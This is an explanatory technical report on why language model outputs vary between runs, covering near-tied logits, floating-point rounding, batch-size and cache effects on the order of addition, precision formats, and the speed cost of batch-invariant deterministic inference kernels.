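# How small changes in input and computation alter what language models write

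## How text is generated token by token, and where small disturbances enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all run on such models. The same model, given the same question and the same settings, often gives different answers. Conditions the user never sees, such as how many other requests the server is handling, can change the reply, and so can an extra space in the question. The change may be as small as a synonym, or it may turn a right answer into a wrong one. How much a small disturbance affects the reply depends on how the model produces text.

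### From scores to text

Language models read and write tokens. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines a token as "a discrete unit of text, typically a word, subword, or character", so "understand" might take up three of them: un, der and stand. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens, and it does so one token at a time:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

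Each factor is the chance of the next token given everything before it. The program writes by working through these factors from left to right.

At every step the model reads the prompt plus whatever it has written so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary can hold 32,000 tokens or well over 100,000. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

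$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out, but neither changes the tokens' ranking. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. With two tokens and a temperature of 1, the first has probability $1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$.

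The program must now pick one token. Under greedy decoding, known to users as temperature 0, it takes the token with the highest score, so each step "is, or should be, deterministic" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Under random sampling, it draws a token according to the probabilities. Either way, the program appends the token to the text, which the model reads at the next step. Ordinary decoding never replaces an earlier token, so a different choice at token 40 becomes part of the input for every later token.

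### Three sources of difference

Two runs of the same task can produce different text because the input changed, the computation changed, or random sampling gave a different result. Users see only that the output varies, so these causes are easy to confuse.

An input can change in an obvious way, such as a reworded question, or in a way that is easy to miss. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model on different graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. The standard prompt wrapper for one of the models tested, Llama 3.2, inserts the day's date, so test runs that crossed midnight gave the model different prompts. This produced up to a 37.6% difference in divergence between GPUs where there would otherwise have been none, and anyone who missed the date change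 would have attributed that difference to the hardware.

The same tokens can produce slightly different logits when the computation changes. Computers round as they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the chip or the other requests in the queue.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes the random draw repeatable. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern serving software samples by adding random noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same noise, so any remaining disagreement between two runs on the same text comes from differences in the logits. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed a provider's output with the same seed, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly.

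In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and varied how they ran them. When only the execution changed, labels flipped where the two leading classes were nearly tied. When the input the model received changed, labels flipped across a wide range of confidence. Their main example of a changed input is padding, the blank tokens that servers add, out of the user's sight, to bring short texts to a common length. In the classifiers built on GPT-2, padding shifted the position number of every real word, and about one comparison in five gave a different label for the same text. Classifiers produce a label rather than running text, so these rates do not transfer to chatbots, but the reasoning does. Rounding usually changes the logits only slightly, while a changed word can move them by any amount.

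Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide the sources of variation differently in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*. They study diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps, and count deliberate changes to decoding settings as a separate source. This report excludes such changes because a user who raises the temperature, for example, has asked for a different procedure. It covers small changes to the prompt, the internal numbers or the order of computation that nobody intends to affect the answer.

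### When a disturbance changes the chosen token

Suppose token A leads token B by a gap $g = z_A - z_B$, and a perturbation adds $\delta_A$ to one logit and $\delta_B$ to the other. The new gap is $g + \delta_A - \delta_B$. B overtakes A exactly when

$$\delta_B - \delta_A > g$$

The size of a disturbance alone therefore doesn't determine whether the choice changes. If both logits rise by 5, the choice stays the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove the same condition for a whole vocabulary: barring exact ties, the greedy choice changes if and only if some other token's logit rises relative to the top token's by more than the original gap between them.

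A cruder version gives a guarantee. If no logit moves by more than $\epsilon$, the difference between two logits can't move by more than $2\epsilon$, so the top token stays on top if it leads the runner-up by more than $2\epsilon$. Kasa and colleagues extend this to a full greedy run by induction. Both runs begin with the same prompt, and as long as the gap exceeds $2\epsilon$ at each step, they choose the same token and so have the same text at the next step. The guarantee ends at the first different token, because after that the two runs have different inputs as well as different computations.

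Suppose token A has a logit of 10.00 and token B has 9.98, with all other tokens far behind. At temperature 1, softmax gives A a probability of 50.5% and B 49.5%. If a small disturbance raises B's logit by 0.03, to 10.01, greedy decoding switches from A to B every time. But A's probability falls only to about 49.75%, which means roughly three fewer A's on average in 400 random draws, a change that is hard to detect. Had B started at 7.00, the same increase would not have changed the greedy choice, and A's probability would have fallen from 95.26% to 95.12%.

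A near tie is a step at which the two highest-scoring tokens are close enough for a small perturbation to swap their order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one from a real model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that token. The gap in the first run was about 0.125 in logits, several times wider than in the worked example. Whether a gap counts as a near tie therefore depends on the size of the disturbance.

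Measurements support this condition. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (van den Bosch, 2026) tested a technique in which a procedure that takes little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. The check groups the same calculations differently, which shifts the logits slightly. Of 2,700 greedy outputs of 100 tokens each, 94% were identical to those from ordinary decoding. The rest first diverged at 47 distinct points, where the top two logits were always within 0.023 of each other. Across all positions, the median gap was 3.0, and only 1.1% of positions had a gap that small.

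Du and colleagues compared two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, on a small model called TinyLlama. Rounding error built up inside the network on every prompt, by about the same amount whether or not the outputs diverged. The median gap, however, was about 0.00001 where the runs split and about 5.9 at comparison steps in runs that agreed.

Sampling reduces the effect of these small disturbances because the softmax changes a token's probability $p$ by only about $p(1-p)$ times a small change in its logit. This effect is largest when $p$ is 0.5 and approaches zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the probabilities changed noticeably only between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

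Near ties also occur when sampling with a shared seed, between the scores after the noise is added. In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) relate how often two runs with the same seed pick different tokens to the total variation distance $D$ between their distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The chance of disagreement at a step lies between $D$ and $2D/(1+D)$. In the worked example $D$ is 0.0075, so the disturbance changes about 1% of draws, whereas it changed every greedy choice. Their measured rates fit these bounds. For example, reducing a model's weights to 8 bits gave a distance of 0.032 and a disagreement rate of 0.039, counting only steps where no token had a probability of 99% or more.

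### How small chances add up

Let $q_t$ be the chance that two runs choose different tokens at step $t$, given that they have agreed so far. The chance that they have diverged by step $N$ is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - q_t)$$

If two runs have a constant 0.1% chance of diverging at each token, about 10% of pairs will have diverged by token 100 and about 63% by token 1,000, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. More than 99% will have diverged by token 5,000, so a long chain of reasoning is almost certain to diverge even though a one-line answer rarely will.

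The constant rate is a rather strong simplification, because divergence is concentrated at a few steps. In *Feedback Shortcut* (2026), which tests another fast but slightly inexact decoding method, near ties (here, two best tokens within 0.1 of each other) made up under 2% of positions before the first divergence. With one round of correction, they accounted for 71% to 95% of first divergences. A long text in which the next token is almost always clear may therefore be safer than a short one with several near ties. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that if independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each logit, the average chance of a flip is about $\rho(0)\,\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\rho(0)$ is the density of gaps between the top two logits near zero. In this idealised case, halving either the noise or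 the number of near ties halves the number of flips.

In van den Bosch's experiments, a prompt that diverged did so at the same position and to the same token whichever guessing procedure ran, so divergence is not an independent random event at each step. For greedy decoding, $q_t$ mostly describes how vulnerable points are distributed across prompts. A user who repeats one safe prompt a thousand times may never see a difference. van den Bosch's 94% agreement over 100 tokens implies a divergence rate of about 0.06% per token, which would mean divergence in about 46% of 1,000-token outputs. That estimate is probably too high for this model, because its long greedy outputs became repetitive, and repetition leaves little uncertainty about the next token.

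Two independently sampled runs agree at a step with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, the chance that both draw the same token, summed over all possible tokens. For the 50.5% and 49.5% pair this is almost exactly one half, even with no disturbance. For a whole text, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) calculates the chance of matching from a given point as the sum, over possible next tokens, of each token's squared probability times the chance of matching from there on. If the chance of agreement were 90% at every step, two runs would match for 100 tokens about three times in 100,000.

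Ordinary sampling can therefore hide the effect of a perturbation. When the two runs have slightly different distributions $p$ and $p'$, the chance that they pick the same token becomes $\sum_i p_i p'_i$. *Hista and Numca* (2026) starts from this expression. In the worked example, the chance is still 0.500 to three decimal places. If someone samples one text before changing a prompt and one after, a difference between the two texts tells them almost nothing about the change.

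### Identical text, first divergence and flip rate

Studies of this variation report three quantities. The first is the share of items on which two runs produce identical token sequences. The second is the first-divergence position, which is the position of the first token at which two runs differ. The third is the flip rate, which is the share of items whose scored result changes between two runs, for example from right to wrong or from a refusal to an answer.

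None of these measures can replace another. Du and colleagues ran a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of programming problems in both number formats. The two formats produced identical text on only 26.2% of problems, but the programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6%. On 100 school mathematics problems, the same model scored 27% in one format and 28% in the other, even though 19 answers changed between right and wrong, nine in one direction and ten in the other.

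The first-divergence position shows where two runs split, but not whether the split matters. Two runs may split early and differ only in wording, or split late on a digit that changes the answer. The new text is also not necessarily worse. In *Feedback Shortcut*, after one round of correction, the altered continuation was almost as probable under exact decoding as the exact continuation, to within 0.01 nats (natural-log units) per token.

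Interpreting flip rates also requires checking what counts as a flip. Kasa and colleagues count any change in the predicted label. Fang and colleagues report changes in the answer separately from changes in correctness, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another. In their example, a model answered a science question with D in one number format and C in two others, when the correct answer was A.

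Researchers interpret these facts in four ways. Many engineers consider the variation a computing fault that can be removed by keeping the arithmetic in the same order. Others see a form of chaos, in which one changed token affects every later step and the runs diverge as two nearly identical weather forecasts do. The programming results above are more consistent with a milder interpretation, that the wording varies a good deal while the meaning or the outcome mostly stays the same. A fourth approach treats the variation as a distribution to be measured, and Yuan and colleagues advise those with enough computing power to sample many runs and report the mean with error bars.

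## First view: outputs vary because of rounding and batching

Engineers who regard variation at temperature 0 as a computing fault can identify where the numbers change, reproduce the change and prevent it by controlling the arithmetic. They argue that because computers round sums, the result can depend on the order of addition, and that the programs that serve language models change this order depending on their load.

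### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractions in floating-point formats, which resemble scientific notation. Each number has a mantissa, which holds the leading digits, and an exponent, which gives the scale, so 3,450 becomes $3.45 \times 10^3$. The mantissa has a fixed length, and the computer discards whatever doesn't fit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) gives an example with a three-digit mantissa, where 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 because the exact total, 1,253.4, needs five digits.

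Real formats use binary digits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, 23 of them for the mantissa. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, so they need half the memory. FP16 has 10 mantissa bits, and BF16, a common choice for running language models, has 7. Just above 1, neighbouring values are $2^{-23}$ (about 0.00000012) apart in FP32, $2^{-10}$ (about 0.001) apart in FP16 and $2^{-7}$ (about 0.0078) apart in BF16. The spacing doubles at every power of two, so between 8 and 16, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0625 apart.

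Yuan and colleagues show what this does to the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The exact total is 1.0043, which BF16 cannot represent. The nearest BF16 values are 1 and 1.0078, and the halfway point between them is about 1.0039.

- If the computer adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which is above the halfway point, so the result rounds up to 1.0078.
- If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

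In the second order, each small number is lost to rounding when it is added on its own, although together they are large enough to change the result. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders here, but it also rounds, though more finely. The sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order in both formats.

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled and summed them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

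A language model computes an enormous number of such sums. Most of its work is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is the sum of many products, often thousands. Attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and normalisation, which rescales values between layers, also add long lists of numbers. Adding the numbers in a different order in any of these steps changes the last digits of the result. These differences pass through the remaining layers to the logits, where they can reverse a near tie.

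### The search for the cause

Rounding explains why adding the same numbers in different orders can give different results, but not why a server would use different orders for the same request. An early reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *A question on determinism* simply attributed the variation to GPU arithmetic, saying that tiny differences occasionally swap two tokens of similar probability.

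In 2023 a rival explanation appeared for why the outputs of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, vary. It was based on a design called a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes a version in which each expert processes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. A token may therefore go to several experts or to none. Servers process requests from different users together, in batches. If each expert's tokens are selected from the whole batch, one user's text can affect which experts process another's.

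The blogger 152334H proposed this idea in a post that Gwern's *'GPT-4' directory* lists as "Non-Determinism in GPT-4 Is Caused by Sparse MoE". A contributor to another OpenAI forum thread, *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set*, explained that under this theory the model is deterministic for a batch but not for a single sequence within it. The same contributor named the order in which GPUs add numbers as the other leading theory.

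The conjecture was right that the other requests in the batch are a cause. But competition for experts can't be the general mechanism, because models without experts vary too. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Two were from the Llama 3 family, which has no experts. None of the five gave repeatable accuracy on every task, and on some tasks the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

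Their much larger figure, a gap of up to about 70 points, is the difference between an imaginary best run and an imaginary worst run. The best run gets a question right if any of the ten actual runs did, and the worst run gets it wrong if any of them did. For one model on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%. No two actual runs differed that much, but the gap shows how many questions the model got right in some runs and wrong in others.

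Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, because they couldn't inspect the servers of the commercial services that ran these models. They suspected batching and the reuse of earlier computations. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output became deterministic. Through a commercial service, with worked examples in the prompt, the same model had given the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the college mathematics questions.

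Most engineers at the time had a different explanation. A GPU's cores work in parallel, and if several add their results to one running total, the order of addition depends on which finishes first. That order varies randomly between runs, so the rounding does too. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, recalled that "like many others" he had believed this (Willison (2025)). Yuan and colleagues also wrote that thread scheduling, the order in which the GPU runs its parallel tasks, determines the order in which numbers are added.

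Thinking Machines Lab refuted the claim that rounding and parallel execution are enough to make results vary. It multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, which ran in parallel and rounded throughout, and got exactly the same bits every time.

GPU programs, known as kernels, can use an operation called an atomic add, in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A language model's forward pass, the computation that turns text into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. Its kernels either give each sum to one core or divide it among several and combine the parts in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which core finishes first. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, also reports that forward-pass kernels avoid atomic operations.

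### How other people's requests change the sums

A server batches requests because a GPU handling one request at a time would leave most of its capacity idle. The number of requests in a batch determines how the kernels divide the work. A large batch has enough separate sums to occupy every core, so each core can perform whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a well-designed kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial totals. A sum of four numbers might change from $((a+b)+c)+d$ to $(a+b)+(c+d)$.

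Both versions are deterministic, but they round differently. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result, yet the two results differed by up to 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because it adds terms as large as a million that mostly cancel out. But any difference means the kernel lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it, or how many.

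According to Gond and colleagues, the standard matrix multiplication in Nvidia's cuBLAS library and common normalisation kernels lack this property. One widely used attention kernel has it in a particular setting. A single kernel without it is enough to make the logits depend on the batch.

The server computes exactly the same results when given exactly the same requests in the same batches, but a user controls only one of those requests and can't predict the rest. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) says the computation can be deterministic for a batch "while not being invariant to which batch your request lands in". The variation comes from the way software divides sums, so it isn't limited to GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab expects the same from servers that run on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips. Fu and colleagues measured variation in token probabilities on both Nvidia and Huawei chips,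 and the variation reached similar levels in different models.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model. The lab generated 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 distinct texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed at token 103, when naming his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

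Queens is part of New York City, so the first split changed nothing of substance. Only eight completions split off there, so most of the 80 versions must have come from later splits among the other 992. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 completions were identical.

This is strong evidence, because the intervention changed only the order of the arithmetic and the variation disappeared completely. It also counts against the 2023 conjecture as a general explanation, because Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture of experts. If tokens from different requests had been competing for its experts, fixing the order of the sums would not have made the outputs identical. GPT-4's design is not public, so the question remains open for that model.

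### Controlled tests of the batch effect

The Feynman test didn't record which batch sizes produced which texts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) controlled the batch size in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They fed fixed texts to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and recorded the highest-scoring next token at 32,640 positions. None of these tokens changed when they ran each text alone a second time, but 62 (0.19%) changed when they ran it in a batch of 32. All 62 changes were among the 1,405 positions where the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart.

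Formats with longer mantissas had fewer changed choices, as expected. In a further comparison of 32,640 positions for each format, a batch of 32 changed 320 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest nonzero change in the gap between the top two logits was 0.0625 in BF16 and 0.0078 in FP16, which matches the step between adjacent numbers in each format for values between 8 and 16. About half of all positions showed no change in either format, because the error was smaller than one step and was rounded away. The gap of 0.125 in the "know" and "have" example from Yuan and colleagues is only two BF16 steps of this size.

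On school mathematics problems, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed 53.8% of its answers when the batch size went from 1 to 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and the choice of token changed at about 0.65% of steps. A constant 0.65% chance of change per step would alter about 54% of answers of that length.

A busier server does not necessarily cause larger errors. Across batch sizes from 2 to 64, the typical disturbance varied by only 3%, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, apparently because the software used the same order of addition for all three. The effect could also disappear by accident. With 512-token texts, the BF16 model gave the same logit gaps at every batch size tested. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed more than half the positions and a batch of 32 disturbed none. On Apple's Metal graphics system, batching did not affect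 the same operations. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty conclude that batch invariance depends on how engineers implement these operations, and that floating-point arithmetic doesn't rule it out. Their results also mean that a flip rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the batch size and text length.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on one prompt, run alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch with 127 other prompts. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, which diverged from the others at token 58. In five later repeats of the whole sweep, Qwen3-8B produced the same text every time. The original difference shows that batching can change a greedy output, but a test of one prompt can't establish how often this happens or that batches of 8 are risky.

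Verma's repeats also suggest that mixtures of experts may be more sensitive to batching, though they aren't the cause of that sensitivity. Qwen3-14B, which has no experts, produced two distinct texts, as did Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture of experts, averaged 3.8. A router chooses experts by score, so a rounding difference could reverse a near tie between two experts as it does between two tokens. This explanation is a guess, because Verma didn't record the routing and the models differ in many other ways.

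Gond and colleagues tested a realistic workload by sending 350 user conversations to Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then at six requests per second so that the server would batch them. They fixed the replies at 512 tokens. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical in both runs, and some replies matched to the end. These replies were far more stable than the BF16 answers in the study by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, but the two studies used different models, tasks and servers.

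### Causes other than batch size

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about an open-source program for serving models, calls varying batch sizes the largest source of nondeterminism. This repeats Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion, so it isn't independent evidence, but the LMSYS article also names a second source, the reuse of cached computations.

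As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse those results and compute only the rest. This changes how the attention kernel groups its sums. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that handles 32 positions at a time, so it processes 128 new positions in four blocks. If 80 of the 128 positions are already in the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it uses three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. The result rounds differently because it combines five partial sums instead of four.

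*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, which prevents batching. The experiment used two serving programs and 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. Without cache reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported log-probability, in all ten configurations. With cache reuse, Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of tasks. Restoring the contents of the cache reproduced the same output. The cache, like the batch, is a condition on the server that affects the arithmetic but isn't part of the request.

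The choice of software has a similar effect. Verma compared two attention kernels, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, that compute the same mathematical function. Switching between them changed Qwen3-8B's text on 55% of 256 mathematics problems, whereas rerunning with the same kernel changed it on fewer than 1% of them. Updating the serving software can therefore change a model's replies even when the model stays the same.

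### How far precision changes the results

Yuan and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how rounding affects whole answers. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, none of them a mixture of experts. Two were versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. These are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The other two were the ordinary chat models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Using greedy decoding, each model attempted two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of programming problems.

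The experiment ran every test in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. It repeated all 12 in BF16, FP16 and FP32. It therefore measures how much results change between reasonable laboratory set-ups, rather than when one user repeats a request.

The Qwen-based reasoning model varied as follows on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

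| Measure across the 12 settings | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, MATH500 (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
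| Problems on which any setting diverged, MATH500 | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average first-divergence position, MATH500 (token) | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. The percentage of heads in 30 fair coin flips has a similar standard deviation, 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation is about 1 point, even though almost every answer diverged somewhere. Most of those divergences either did not change the result or cancelled out in the average.

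The other models varied less on AIME'24 in BF16: 4.60 points for the Llama-based reasoning model, 1.92 for the Llama chat model and 1.71 for the Qwen chat model. The models differed even more in how much their answer lengths varied. The standard deviation was 211 tokens for the Qwen chat model and 9,190 for the reasoning model built on the same family. Yuan and colleagues allowed reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and chat models only 2,048, so the reasoning models had many more steps at which to diverge and could differ much more in length. They also found that the two most likely tokens in the reasoning models often had very similar probabilities. Both factors make long reasoning fragile, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

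Yuan and colleagues measured the disturbance by tracking how much the probability of the chosen token varied between settings before the texts diverged. For the Qwen-based reasoning model on MATH500, with A100 GPUs, the standard deviation averaged about 0.0039 in BF16 and 0.00055 in FP16. This sevenfold difference is close to the eightfold difference in spacing that FP16's three extra mantissa bits provide. Batch size had little effect on the standard deviation. Using four GPUs instead of two increased it in most tests on the L40S but often decreased it on the A100.

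Higher precision usually reduced the variation, but not on every measure. The Llama-based reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 varied by 6.00 points in FP16 and by 4.60 in the less precise BF16. Some outputs still differed in FP32. The study's main text reports that 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged in FP32, while its appendix gives the 5.8% in the table above. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's answers diverged even in FP32, though on average only after about 5,800 tokens.

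Random sampling doesn't remove this variation either. Yuan and colleagues also sampled several answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the scores. Across six combinations of batch size and GPU count, the Qwen-based reasoning model's average on MATH500 had a standard deviation of 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On AIME'24, with 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation was higher in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). They attribute this reversal to the small number of problems. It suggests that when many sampled answers are averaged, the effect of precision on a short test is too small to measure reliably.

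### Where the two explanations agree and differ

Yuan and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab agree that outputs vary because the order of addition varies, but they disagree about what changes that order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence by Yuan and colleagues, about results that vary "based on execution order", as an example of what it considers a mistaken belief that the order changes because parallel threads finish at different times.

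On this point the evidence favours Thinking Machines Lab. If threads finishing in random order caused the variation, repeating a computation under identical conditions should sometimes change the result. It never did in the repeated matrix multiplication, and no token choice changed in the reruns by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues don't depend on the disputed sentence, because the team deliberately varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, each of which can change the order of addition in a repeatable way.

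The two accounts lead to different remedies. Yuan and colleagues make each rounding error smaller, either with FP32 or with LayerCast, a method that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. This helps no matter what changes the order of addition, including a different type of GPU, but some outputs still diverge because very close ties remain. Thinking Machines Lab instead makes the rounding errors the same every time, and all 1,000 texts in its test were identical. That guarantee covers changes in server load but not a different GPU or a new software version, either of which may add the same numbers in another order.

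## What it takes to make outputs identical, and what that leaves unsettled

To make rounding errors the same every time, engineers need kernels that add a request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Most operations in a language model already meet this requirement because they handle each number separately. Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three that sum over many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

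### Fixing the order of addition

The usual form of normalisation, RMSNorm, squares the numbers that represent a token, averages the squares and divides each number by the square root of that average. Each token has its own sum, so a kernel can give each sum to one core. Going from 200 tokens to 2,000 only gives each core more sums to compute. When there are fewer tokens than cores, the simplest batch-invariant kernel leaves the spare cores idle instead of splitting the sums. This loses little time because small batches run quickly anyway.

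In matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output grid into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes all of the tile's sums in full. A 1,024 by 1,024 output makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a GPU with more than 100 cores. Ordinary libraries then split each sum across cores, and for very small batches they switch to a different hardware instruction, either of which can change the order of addition. To avoid this, Thinking Machines Lab compiled one configuration for all sizes, which made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

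Attention is harder because its sums run over the whole text so far. The model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. To write the next token, it compares the current position with every key and adds up the values, weighted by how well the keys match. Each request adds only one token at a time, so a GPU with few requests is mostly idle unless the kernel splits this long sum. A kernel that never split it could be very slow on long texts.

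Suppose the model has stored keys and values for 1,000 tokens. An ordinary kernel divides them into as many splits as it needs to keep the GPU busy. If it needs four, each covers 250 tokens. On a busier server it might need only two, each covering 500, and the partial sums would round differently. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the splits instead of their number. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three splits of 256 and one of 232. When the text reaches 1,001 tokens, the last split grows to 233 and the others stay the same.

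Servers can still disturb these boundaries by cutting long prompts into chunks. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a chunk limit of 8,192 tokens. The first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, so with splits of 2,048 tokens, the chunk would end 144 tokens into that prompt's second split. SGLang's deterministic mode ends the chunk at the split boundary instead.

All this assumes that a kernel gives the same result when it repeats the same computation, but some kernels don't. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran one prompt by itself through Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU, using greedy decoding, and got different texts. The variation disappeared when they turned off Nvidia's cuDNN attention kernel. In one case, a logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step at that size, which reversed the order of two tokens.

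### What determinism costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU, using vLLM, an open-source serving program. The default version took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on the same kernels and reduced the slowdown. In one of its tests, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt in 50 trials, and the deterministic mode always produced one. Two later studies, *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), measured much higher costs on larger models:

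| Measured by | Deterministic system | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with batch-invariant kernels | 62% more time |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | 24% to 36% lower throughput |
| Zhao and colleagues | Batch-invariant kernels | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
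| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

The highest ratios came from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the slower mode could handle them. Determinism can also slow replies to users who don't need it. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode. If one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply, all of them used the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

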